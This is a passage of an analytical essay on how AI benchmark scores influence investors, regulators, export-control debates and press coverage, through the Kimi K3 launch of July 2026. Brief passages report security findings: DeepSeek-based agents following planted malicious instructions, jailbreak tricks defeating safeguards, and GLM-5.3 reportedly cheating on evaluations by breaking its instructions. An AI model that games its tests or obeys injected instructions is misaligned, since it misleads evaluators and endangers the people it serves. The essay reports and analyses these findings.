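OpenAI and many other developers have raised most of their money privately, so they have no daily share price that would show how investors react to a benchmark score. The evidence is usually that a funding round followed a high score. In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced a programming agent, Devin, with a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, against 1.96% for the best earlier system working without help. The next month it raised $175 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Cognition had tested Devin on 570 problems, a quarter of the benchmark, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so luck can't explain the jump. But investors might have paid the same without the score, because the launch also included a demonstration video that millions of people watched, and the founders were well-known competitive programmers.

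Economists now study this link too. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, connects a property of benchmarks with how AI companies get funding.

On the prediction market Polymarket, people bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. Polymarket has settled these bets by checking whose model has the highest rating on Arena's leaderboard at a set time. The payout is the same whether the winning model leads by one point or 100. Suppose one model is truly five points better than another, and each rating has a standard error of five points. The standard error of the difference is then about 7.1 points, so the better model will finish behind about 24% of the time. When that happens, people who bet on it lose money even though they were right about which model was better.

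Bets on Arena's rankings also depend on the contract's terms. Arena can adjust its ratings for the length and formatting of answers, but Polymarket's contracts in 2025 used the unadjusted ratings. When GPT-5 launched that August, it took first place on the adjusted ranking, but bettors sharply cut OpenAI's chances because Google's model was doing better on the unadjusted one. Developers who test private variants on Arena may also know more than the rest of the market, since they can see how a model is doing before the public does.

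The sums bet on leaderboards are small compared with those in the stock market, and a bettor who predicts the leaderboard correctly has not misjudged anything. The harm would come if investors elsewhere treated the odds as a forecast of which company will have the most useful model.

### How far a score should move an estimate

An investor who knows that a test is unreliable can simply pay less attention to it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, provide a simple model of a score that makes this precise:

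s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here s is the score, q is the model's real quality, ξ is systematic bias from causes such as contamination, ε is random noise, and B is the benchmark's validity. The noise grows as B falls.

If quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, an investor should revise an estimate of q by a fraction w of any surprise in the score:

w = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(ξ) + Var(ε)/B²)

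Suppose the investor's uncertainty about quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise has one of 5, B is 1 and there is no bias. Then w is 0.8, and a score 10 points above expectations should raise the estimate by 8 points. If B falls to 0.5 because the test has aged, the noise doubles and w drops to 0.5, so the same surprise should raise the estimate by only 5 points. An ageing test therefore misleads investors who keep using the old weight, but not those who know that it has aged. To adjust the weight, investors need information about the test as well as the score.

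Benchmark scores are harder to discount when an investor needs to know how large a difference is. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 AI models with 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI was getting cheaper. Following the same models over time, as statistical agencies do with software, Zhu estimated that prices fell by 0.10 log points a year, or about 10%. The estimate rose to 0.73 log points, or about 52%, when Zhu used the benchmark scores to adjust for the models' quality.

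Zhu then left out benchmarks flagged for contamination. The models' ranking hardly changed (agreement of 0.998), but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year. Depending on the direction, a change of that size would turn an annual fall of 52% into one of 21% or 70%. Leaving out the benchmarks had changed the estimated distances between the models. For example, if three models' abilities change from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 5, their ranking is the same, but the best one now offers much more for its price.

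This seriously limits the best defence of benchmarks, which is that their rankings mostly agree. A ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing a model, but an investor who wants to know whether competition is destroying profits also needs to know how far apart the models are. Neither version of the index shows what customers pay for finished work. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length used more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

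### Revenue and use

Investors may not rely much on benchmark scores, because they can also see what customers buy. The most direct evidence for this comes from *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026). *AI Premium* uses records of 380 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to build a measure of AI use from the growth in tokens, spending and users. It then estimates how closely each company's share price moved with that measure.

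Shares that moved most closely with AI use later earned higher returns. A portfolio that bought these shares and bet against those least connected to AI use gained an average of 0.641% a week, or about 33% a year without compounding. The extra return was large for shares that moved with use by paying and experienced users, long prompts and closed models, but not for those that moved with casual use or open-weight models.

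This is fairly good evidence that share prices reflect something about AI use. It is weaker evidence that investors ignore scores, because Borri and colleagues did not measure the effect of scores. Users often try a new model because it tops a leaderboard, so scores could affect share prices by changing use. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and the returns come from a short period in which AI shares did very well.

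Investors also have a good reason to prefer evidence about use. Gans, in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models what happens when an organisation chooses an AI system by its benchmark score but has a different mix of tasks. Write L for the system's error rate on each kind of task, b for that task's share of the benchmark, and u for its share of the organisation's work. Then:

error rate at work − error rate on the benchmark = Σ (u − b)L

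If a system gets 2% of routine tasks and 30% of unusual ones wrong, its error rate is 4.8% on a benchmark with 90% routine tasks and 16% in an office where half the work is unusual. Gans argues that such gaps are predictable and not just noise. An investor could estimate them by asking what work a company's customers do. Customers who renew their contracts have already seen how the system performs on that work.

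But revenue comes later than benchmark scores, which appear in the launch post, because a customer may take months to test a model and sign a contract. Investors who wait for revenue figures avoid some of the benchmark's errors but may miss a real change in which company has the best model. Scores are therefore likely to matter most for young companies and new models, which have few sales.

### What companies tell investors

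A company's claims about capability carry more legal risk when it wants to sell shares to the public. In the United States, the company first describes its business and risks in a document called a registration statement. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in that document more easily than over a misleading claim in a launch post.

Anthropic's registration statement contains a capability claim that no published score could confirm. In an amendment of 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI progress, which can be met by either an observed or an expected speed-up. It based this judgement on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models.

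Five days earlier, the evaluator METR had provided outside evidence in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

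Anthropic's reason is plausible, but investors still cannot check the evidence that most supports METR's conclusion. Anyone can see public benchmark results, but many of the tests are old or contaminated. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a company's statements can err on the low side too.

Chinese developers have also gone public. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Six months earlier, it had introduced its GLM-4.5 model as third in the world on an average of 12 benchmarks. Seven of the 12 tested reasoning, three tested work with tools and two tested coding. The average gave reasoning more than half the weight, so a developer strong in coding might have ranked lower than its customers would have ranked it. To interpret such a rank, investors need to know which tests were averaged.

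The best-known enforcement cases over false claims about AI involve cruder deceptions than a flattering benchmark score. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways that they did not. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. The prosecutors alleged that he claimed high rates of automation when the rate was effectively zero and workers abroad completed the purchases.

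One consumer case concerned Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, and that Workado had fitted its model only to academic writing. The 98% figure might have been fair for essays, but it was misleading for the blog posts and other text that customers wanted to check. The Commission ordered the company to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The same reasoning could apply to a developer who presented a score on science questions as proof of general ability, but a vague claim like "intelligent" would be much harder to disprove than "98% accurate".

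### Who pays for the tests

If investors want better evidence, someone has to pay for it. Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies will pay for too little. A valid test helps regulators, customers, researchers and rival developers, most of whom pay nothing, so its maker receives only a share α of the value it creates. Let I be spending on the test, V the value to society of validity B, and C the cost. Society does best where

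V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

while a private company stops where

αV′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

Because α is below one, the company stops spending before it reaches the best amount for society. Suppose that spending I million dollars on a test creates 20√I million dollars of value. The best amount for society is $100 million, but a company that captures 30% of the value would spend only $9 million. A different formula for value would change the size of the shortfall, but the company would still spend too little.

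The paper adds that the problem gets worse as models improve, because a question helps to separate two models only if it is about as hard as they can manage, and few people can write questions that difficult. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, similarly observes from industry experience that raising scores is expensive, but developers know much better how to do it than anyone knows how to build a meaningful test of the best models.

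Esposito and Zhang support the claim of scarcity with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more an hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for those doing the hardest tasks than for those doing the easiest, after the researchers adjusted for field, credentials and experience.

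These figures show that expert work on AI is expensive, but not that companies buy too little of it. A high premium could equally mean that companies are competing hard to buy it. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has measured α. They also assume in their model that hard questions need rare human experts, but AI systems now find many of the faults in existing tests, and unsolved mathematical problems are very hard questions that nobody has to invent.

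Another reason for care is that micro1 employs Esposito as its chief economist, according to the company's page for Esposito and Zhang's paper. The paper recommends more public money for evaluation and suggests that experts' current pay may be too low for the value of their work. Both would probably benefit micro1, which supplies such experts. The paper's economic argument about shared benefits is standard and readers can check each step, so micro1's interest doesn't make it wrong. The pay data are harder to check because they come from micro1 itself.

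Esposito and Zhang also expect companies to influence which questions a test includes. In their model, the incentive to do so grows with the reward for a high score and with how easily outsiders can sway the test's makers. A funding round that depends on a leaderboard would raise that reward. To counter this, they propose that the makers keep the current questions secret but publish how they run the test, choose the experts who write its questions and check for contamination. Esposito and Zhang also want the makers to be independent of the companies whose models they test.

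Evaluators' finances show why independence would help. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in August 2026 that it had invested in Vals, which tests AI models on professional work. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives as one reason that public benchmarks become saturated, leak into training data or turn into targets. Andreessen Horowitz also owns stakes in AI developers, including OpenAI and Mistral, so it can profit from both the tests and the companies whose models are tested. Developers already use Vals's results to promote their models. For example, *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) records that Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model on Vals's test of financial analysis.

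Other evaluators have similar ties. Andreessen Horowitz co-led a $100 million investment in LMArena in May 2025, and LMArena began selling evaluations to developers that September. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from developers for its assessments. But it needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal data, and Anthropic could decide what METR published. Some companies sell both tests and training data, which makes their verification less trustworthy, according to notes on a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026). Such a supplier would know the test's contents while selling material that could raise a customer's score.

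None of these ties shows that an evaluator changed a result. Evaluators also have a reason not to, since their scores would lose their value if they became known for selling good ones. But the same incentive didn't stop credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, from giving top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. Investors can at least ask who paid for a test and whether the developer could have blocked publication of the results.

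### Isolating the effect of a score

To show that a score moved a share price, a researcher would need to know what investors had expected, because a high score that everyone predicted should not move the price. Prediction markets could help, because their odds just before a release give a rough forecast of the model's rank. The researcher could then test whether larger surprises led to larger abnormal returns, after accounting for the model's price, its popularity and other news that day.

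One launch would not be enough to detect whether a surprising benchmark score affects a company's share price. If the shares vary by about 2% a day for unrelated reasons, and the score moves them by 0.5%, detecting the effect would take about 125 launches at the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). Measuring only the minutes around publication would exclude much of the unrelated movement, but developers usually release the scores, the model and its price at the same moment, which makes the effect of the scores hard to isolate.

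Score corrections would be a cleaner test of whether benchmarks move share prices, because the score changes while the model stays the same. OpenAI altered a rival's listed score by nearly ten points within about three hours of launching GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis rebuilt its whole index that autumn. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attracted most of the attention in both cases, but the index also ranks models from Alphabet and Meta, whose shares trade every weekday. If those shares moved when the index changed, with no new model and no other news, the change in scores would be the most likely reason.

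## How benchmark scores reach governments

Unlike most investors, governments can commission their own tests, and the United States and Britain do. Scores can still mislead officials if the measurement is wrong, if a minister summarises a good measurement badly, or if a legislator uses a fair summary to justify a decision it doesn't support. Better tests would prevent only the first of these problems.

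### The order to assess Chinese models

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, tells CAISI to study China's leading models and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". This instruction concerns the models' political content, not their ability. In another passage, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, the plan orders CAISI to assess security flaws and foreign influence that could come from using adversaries' AI systems in the American economy.

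NIST, CAISI's parent agency, states in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that CAISI's tasks include assessing the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition in AI.

The plan also assumes that America currently leads, and that the risks in its best models are therefore probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. An American lead was a reasonable assumption in 2025, and CAISI's results supported it. But the agency measures that lead for an administration that has already announced it, which is a good reason to read CAISI's tables as well as the statements about them.

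### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, summarised the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

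In December, CAISI republished many of the scores alongside those of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The first column of scores shows the higher of GPT-5's and Claude Opus 4's scores on each test. gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight model.

| Field | Test | Best closed US model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
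| Cyber | Cybench | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Knowledge | MMMLU | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| Science | GPQA | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| Math | SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Math | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Lutnick's phrase "far behind" is a fair description of DeepSeek's hacking scores, which were 30 points or more below the best American ones, but on MMLU-Pro the difference was 1.2 points. NIST noted in its list of findings that the gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, but Lutnick left this out of his sentence.

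The result also depends on which American model is compared. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests and lost only the two on hacking. So a company that wanted a model it could download and modify would not have found American AI dominant. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a much smaller model, though, and cheaper to run. Still, CAISI's table already showed the weakness of American open-weight models that later worried the House committees.

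Lutnick also said that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's security tests were better evidence for that claim, since a low score on a programming test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. These results are a good reason for an agency to keep DeepSeek's models away from its email, but they cover only one Chinese company, not all "foreign AI".

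The finding on cost was also broader than its evidence. NIST stated in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the result it gave below was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

CAISI described Kimi more soberly, as the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That is mostly right, but Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI didn't mention in its written findings that Kimi had the highest score in the table on SMT 2025, a math competition, though its lead over GPT-5 was only 1.3 points and may have been luck.

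None of these summaries changed a score, and CAISI published the full table each time. But a minister's statement reaches more people than a table does, and an official who had read only Lutnick's statement would have had little warning that Chinese open-weight models were already competitive.

### The House chairs' report

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They wrote in the foreword that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security", particularly cybersecurity. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their 12 recommendations, which include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and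 sensitive infrastructure, and testing them systematically.

For the claim about cybersecurity, the foreword cites two assessments of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu launched in August. NIST had identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. An American developer had reported that it was about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, which are programs that use software flaws to break into a system.

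NIST's finding compares GLM-5.3 only with other open-weight models, so the evidence of how close it is to the best closed models has to come from the developer's report. The foreword doesn't name the developer, but it is evidently Anthropic, whose researchers published such a test in September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so the comparison should be checked independently.

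*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a separate test by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, and in other evaluations it broke its instructions. Some of its scores may therefore overstate its skill, though criminals using the model wouldn't need it to follow a test's rules.

If Anthropic's comparison is exactly right, the lead the chairs dismissed had shrunk by a month or two at most. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, which is at the short end of UK AISI's earlier estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking. The lag is more than five months when counted from February, when Anthropic's staff reportedly got access to Mythos Preview. The bigger change was in what a model a few months behind could do. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview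 too dangerous for general release, and now anyone could download a similar model.

The chairs' own example supports the same conclusion. In September and October 2026, hackers broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek V4 had been far behind the best American models at hacking in CAISI's spring tests, so unless DeepSeek had improved a great deal since then, its long lag did not protect these institutions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had argued in June that officials should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are" (CNAS (2026)).

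Zhipu's lag also depended on the field. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the previous Zhipu model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, but at hacking it matched one from February 2026. It was therefore six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking. Hacking had been one of DeepSeek V4's weakest fields, so a rule such as "Chinese models are worse at hacking" doesn't carry over from one company to another.

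Garbarino had been more exact earlier in the investigation. In a statement to CNBC that Slashdot reproduced, he called it "highly alarming" that a Chinese open-weight model could reportedly match leading American ones in certain tasks, such as finding software flaws. He was probably referring to GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had reported that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities in tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. Because Garbarino limited his claim to "certain tasks", it is compatible with the four-month lag that CAISI reported.

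The committees also used a ranking to argue that America lacks a good open-weight alternative. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A ranking doesn't show how far behind a model is, but this one is consistent with the older CAISI scores for gpt-oss and with the models companies chose. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year. Airbnb told the committees that an assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handled about 80,000 customer interactions a day.

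The evidence from companies gives less support to the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models could take years, as removing equipment made by the telecoms company Huawei did. DoorDash estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could move most other uses to other models almost immediately. Other companies may depend on these models more heavily, and software that nobody has traced to a Chinese model would be harder to replace.

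A ban on federal use doesn't require a benchmark. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state government devices in January 2025 over fears about data collection, eight months before CAISI published anything on DeepSeek. The chairs' proposed bar also depends on where a model comes from, not on its score. Capability scores matter more for judging how much such a ban would hurt contractors, who lose little by giving up a weak model but more by giving up the best one they can afford.

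### Thresholds in law and company policy

The European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a formal legal role. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classed as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators are to judge with appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The developer of such a model must also test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

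In practice, classification depends mainly on training compute rather than benchmark scores. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A developer can contest this by arguing that its model is less risky than the presumption implies, and low benchmark scores would be natural evidence. The European Commission can also add a model to the class if it falls below the threshold. Annex XIII lists the criteria for such decisions, which include benchmark results as well as the model's size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, and numbers of business and other users.

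Salaudeen and colleagues were right that the Act uses benchmark performance to classify risk, but a bad benchmark is unlikely to determine a model's classification on its own. The Act also relies on the computing power used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If regulators respond by relying more on capability tests, the quality of those tests will matter more.

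The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. A saturated test is a poor way to apply this definition, since a regulator relying on GPQA Diamond would have to treat Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as equal to GPT-6 Astra.

Developers usually want high scores to attract customers, but a legal threshold also gives them a reason to want low ones, which could spare them extra duties. A developer could get a low score without falsifying results by limiting how much text the model can generate during the test and making little effort to draw out its full ability. A regulator would have to check for weak testing as well as contamination.

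The Commission's own scientists have warned about relying on benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They found problems in the tests themselves, such as contamination and poor documentation, and in the competition around them, which rewards record scores more than careful testing. They also criticised testing a model only once, usually on text alone, when people use it over many exchanges and with images and other software. A shorter paper on the review, *AI Benchmarks*, concludes that benchmarking "may be ill-suited to provide the assurances required by policymakers".

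The review collected papers that discuss benchmarks' shortcomings, so it can't show how often benchmarks fail or whether a regulator has misclassified a model because of one. It does show that fixing one problem, such as contamination, would leave many others. Eriksson and colleagues object to disproportionate trust in benchmarks, which is compatible with the AI Act's use of them as one criterion among several.

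American rules have relied less on scores. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government develop benchmarks for monitoring open-weight models and keep the option of restricting access to them, but it did not propose restrictions at the time.

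AI companies have capability thresholds too. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its tests could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do so. Under a policy like this, an inconclusive test leads to more caution. If the policy had required a clear positive result, the model's safeguards would have stayed the same.

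### Chip controls and lobbying

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules set limits on the performance of the chips, not of AI models, but people cite models' benchmark scores when they debate whether the controls work.

IAPS (2025), a think tank, told the White House that Chinese developers were only about six months behind, and blamed export controls for being too weak. In January of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. He considered this normal progress and no sign that the controls had failed. IAPS and Amodei interpreted similar figures differently, but both wanted tighter controls.

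In June 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, played down the risk of chip smuggling and warned that strict controls could make American companies lose foreign markets. Reuters quoted him as saying China was perhaps three to six months behind. The White House then clarified that he meant models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, an important difference in a debate about chips.

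Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China, so it stood to gain from looser export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in AI. No benchmark could produce that figure, but it supported the case for looser controls in the same way a benchmark score would.

None of these lags can settle whether the controls work, because the relevant quantity is

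effect of the controls = lag with controls − lag without controls

and nobody can observe the lag without controls. If Chinese developers would have drawn level by 2025 with unlimited chips, a six-month lag means the controls bought six months. If they would have been six months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing measurable. IAPS and Sacks could accept the same score and still disagree about what to do.

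A score doesn't show how a developer achieved it either. The House chairs argue that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, though Zhipu did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If distillation explains most of the progress, stopping the fake accounts used for it may be more urgent than restricting chips, and Chinese developers may find it easier to follow closely than to overtake. Ahmed said that pressures on Chinese companies, including export controls and a crackdown on distillation, might stretch their lag to nine months. To separate the two causes, officials would need evidence about chips and training data, which benchmarks don't provide.

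Companies and commentators also cite the gap in debates that have little to do with chips. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. After the launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) cited the model's standing to argue against limits on open-weight models. The headline is accurate at most for open-weight models, and the article describes China as closing the gap. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited Epoch AI's figure of a seven-month average lag in testimony that urged Congress to respond decisively to Chinese copying of American models.

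A lobbyist can cite a correct figure and still ask for something that doesn't follow from it. To support its argument, OpenAI needs evidence that state laws slow American developers enough to matter, and the size of DeepSeek's lag isn't evidence of that. People with opposite requests probably cite a small lag because it makes almost any request sound more urgent.

### Chinese uses of the same figures

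Chinese media follow the rankings too, and in Beijing the shrinking gap that Washington treats as a warning is good news about national industry. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported the 3% gap of October 2026 as evidence that a wider group of Chinese developers was matching DeepSeek's advances. Bloomberg Intelligence had drawn a similar conclusion in July, when it put the gap at 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*).

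Some Chinese experts doubt that China has overtaken America. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, cautioned that successful open-weight releases had led people to think it had, when the real gap might be widening. His company was raising money and competing for chips, which gave him some reason to stress the difficulty and some reason to boast.

There is little public evidence that Chinese officials base decisions on these rankings. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified that Chinese policymakers are aiming to put AI to use, not to reach AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) stresses that cheap open models help China spread AI through factories, logistics and robotics, which then generate useful data. If widespread use is the main goal, a cheap, adequate model may matter more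 to Beijing than first place on a leaderboard, and American officials who watch only the leaderboard could miss China's progress.

Beijing may soon need capability tests for another reason, because it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. CNAS (2026) pointed out in July that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements about which models are safe to release openly may be wrong, and that a model released by mistake would spread worldwide. Zhipu had to make such a judgement about GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks but held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners.

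### Why officials act on imperfect scores

Officials can't wait for perfect tests. Models change every few months, and refusing to act until a benchmark is beyond criticism is also a decision. How good the evidence has to be depends on what they are deciding. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm H, and p is the probability that the threat is real. On average the precaution is worth taking if

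p > C / H

If a harm would cost 20 times as much as the precaution against it, a 5% chance of that harm is enough to justify the precaution. Even a mediocre test of AI hacking ability could therefore justify telling hospitals to patch their software sooner. If the precaution costs half as much as the harm, the chance of harm has to exceed 50%, and the same test might not be enough. This comparison leaves out side effects such as retaliation, which raise the threshold for hostile measures.

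UK AISI treats its lag estimate of four to seven months as roughly the time defenders may have before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. An error of a month or two is tolerable for that purpose, because the advice to prepare now would be the same.

Governments also have evidence other than benchmark scores. CAISI looks at cost, security and downloads, and the House committees collected company documents and received classified briefings. Intelligence agencies can study chip purchases, data centres and the movement of researchers, all of which are harder to inflate than a score. An official who knows the size of a Chinese developer's chip supply may reasonably discount a surprisingly high result, or take it more seriously if that supply has just doubled.

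Outsiders can't check classified evidence, and some of it may be less independent than it looks. If a briefing estimates that China is six months behind because its writers relied on CAISI's ratings or Epoch's index, a committee that then reads the same ratings or index gets no independent confirmation. Members with access can ask which tests the estimate came from and whether it would change if those tests were wrong.

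## The Kimi K3 launch of July 2026

On Thursday 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. By the end of Friday, Axios had announced the end of America's lead in AI, a White House adviser had cited the model to argue against regulation, and chip shares had fallen in New York and Taipei. The benchmark scores that prompted these reactions were mostly sound. Most of the errors were in what people said the scores meant.

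### What the launch scores measured

Moonshot wrote in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance "still trails" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The post includes a table of 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, Sol on 19, and Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly older Anthropic model, on 30. Six of the 12 wins over Fable 5 were by one point or less, and two were on tests Moonshot built. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%.

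The count depends on which tests are in the table, and it puts K3 ahead of Sol even though Moonshot itself ranked Sol higher. Of the 35 tests, 24 cover vision or work with tools, and scaling01 points out that none covers hacking, biology, long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran the model on FrontierMath, K3 scored below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum effort setting throughout. It listed nearly all the rival models at their maximum too, so the setting was not an unfair advantage in itself. But Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Kimi K3* that K3 typically uses many more tokens at this setting than Fable 5 or Sol does in similar tests. Moonshot also often ran K3 in its own coding software, but this seems to have helped little, at least on the coding test DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's software and 67.3% with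 a neutral alternative. Fable 5's scores may be slightly too low because Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable refused.

Independent results arrived within a day. K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which covers building web pages. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 also tied with Sol in Arena's general text ranking and finished above the standard version of Opus 4.8. Arena's rankings measure what voters like, and they had already misled people about Llama 4. Axios also warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 would do real work.

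On Friday, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 third on its index with 57 points, behind Fable 5 and Sol and roughly level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 came first on a test of automating office software and second on a private test of long office tasks. Moonshot could not have seen the private test's tasks, so K3's result there is good evidence that its strength did not come only from training on public benchmarks.

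### From third place to "erased"

Axios ran its best-known story about the launch under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. It cited Arena's rankings, in which K3 had beaten Fable 5 only at front-end coding. Below the headline, Axios wrote more carefully that K3 had caught up to models that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago", which is still a lag of some weeks. A day later, in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Axios wrote that K3 had "all but erased" the lead.

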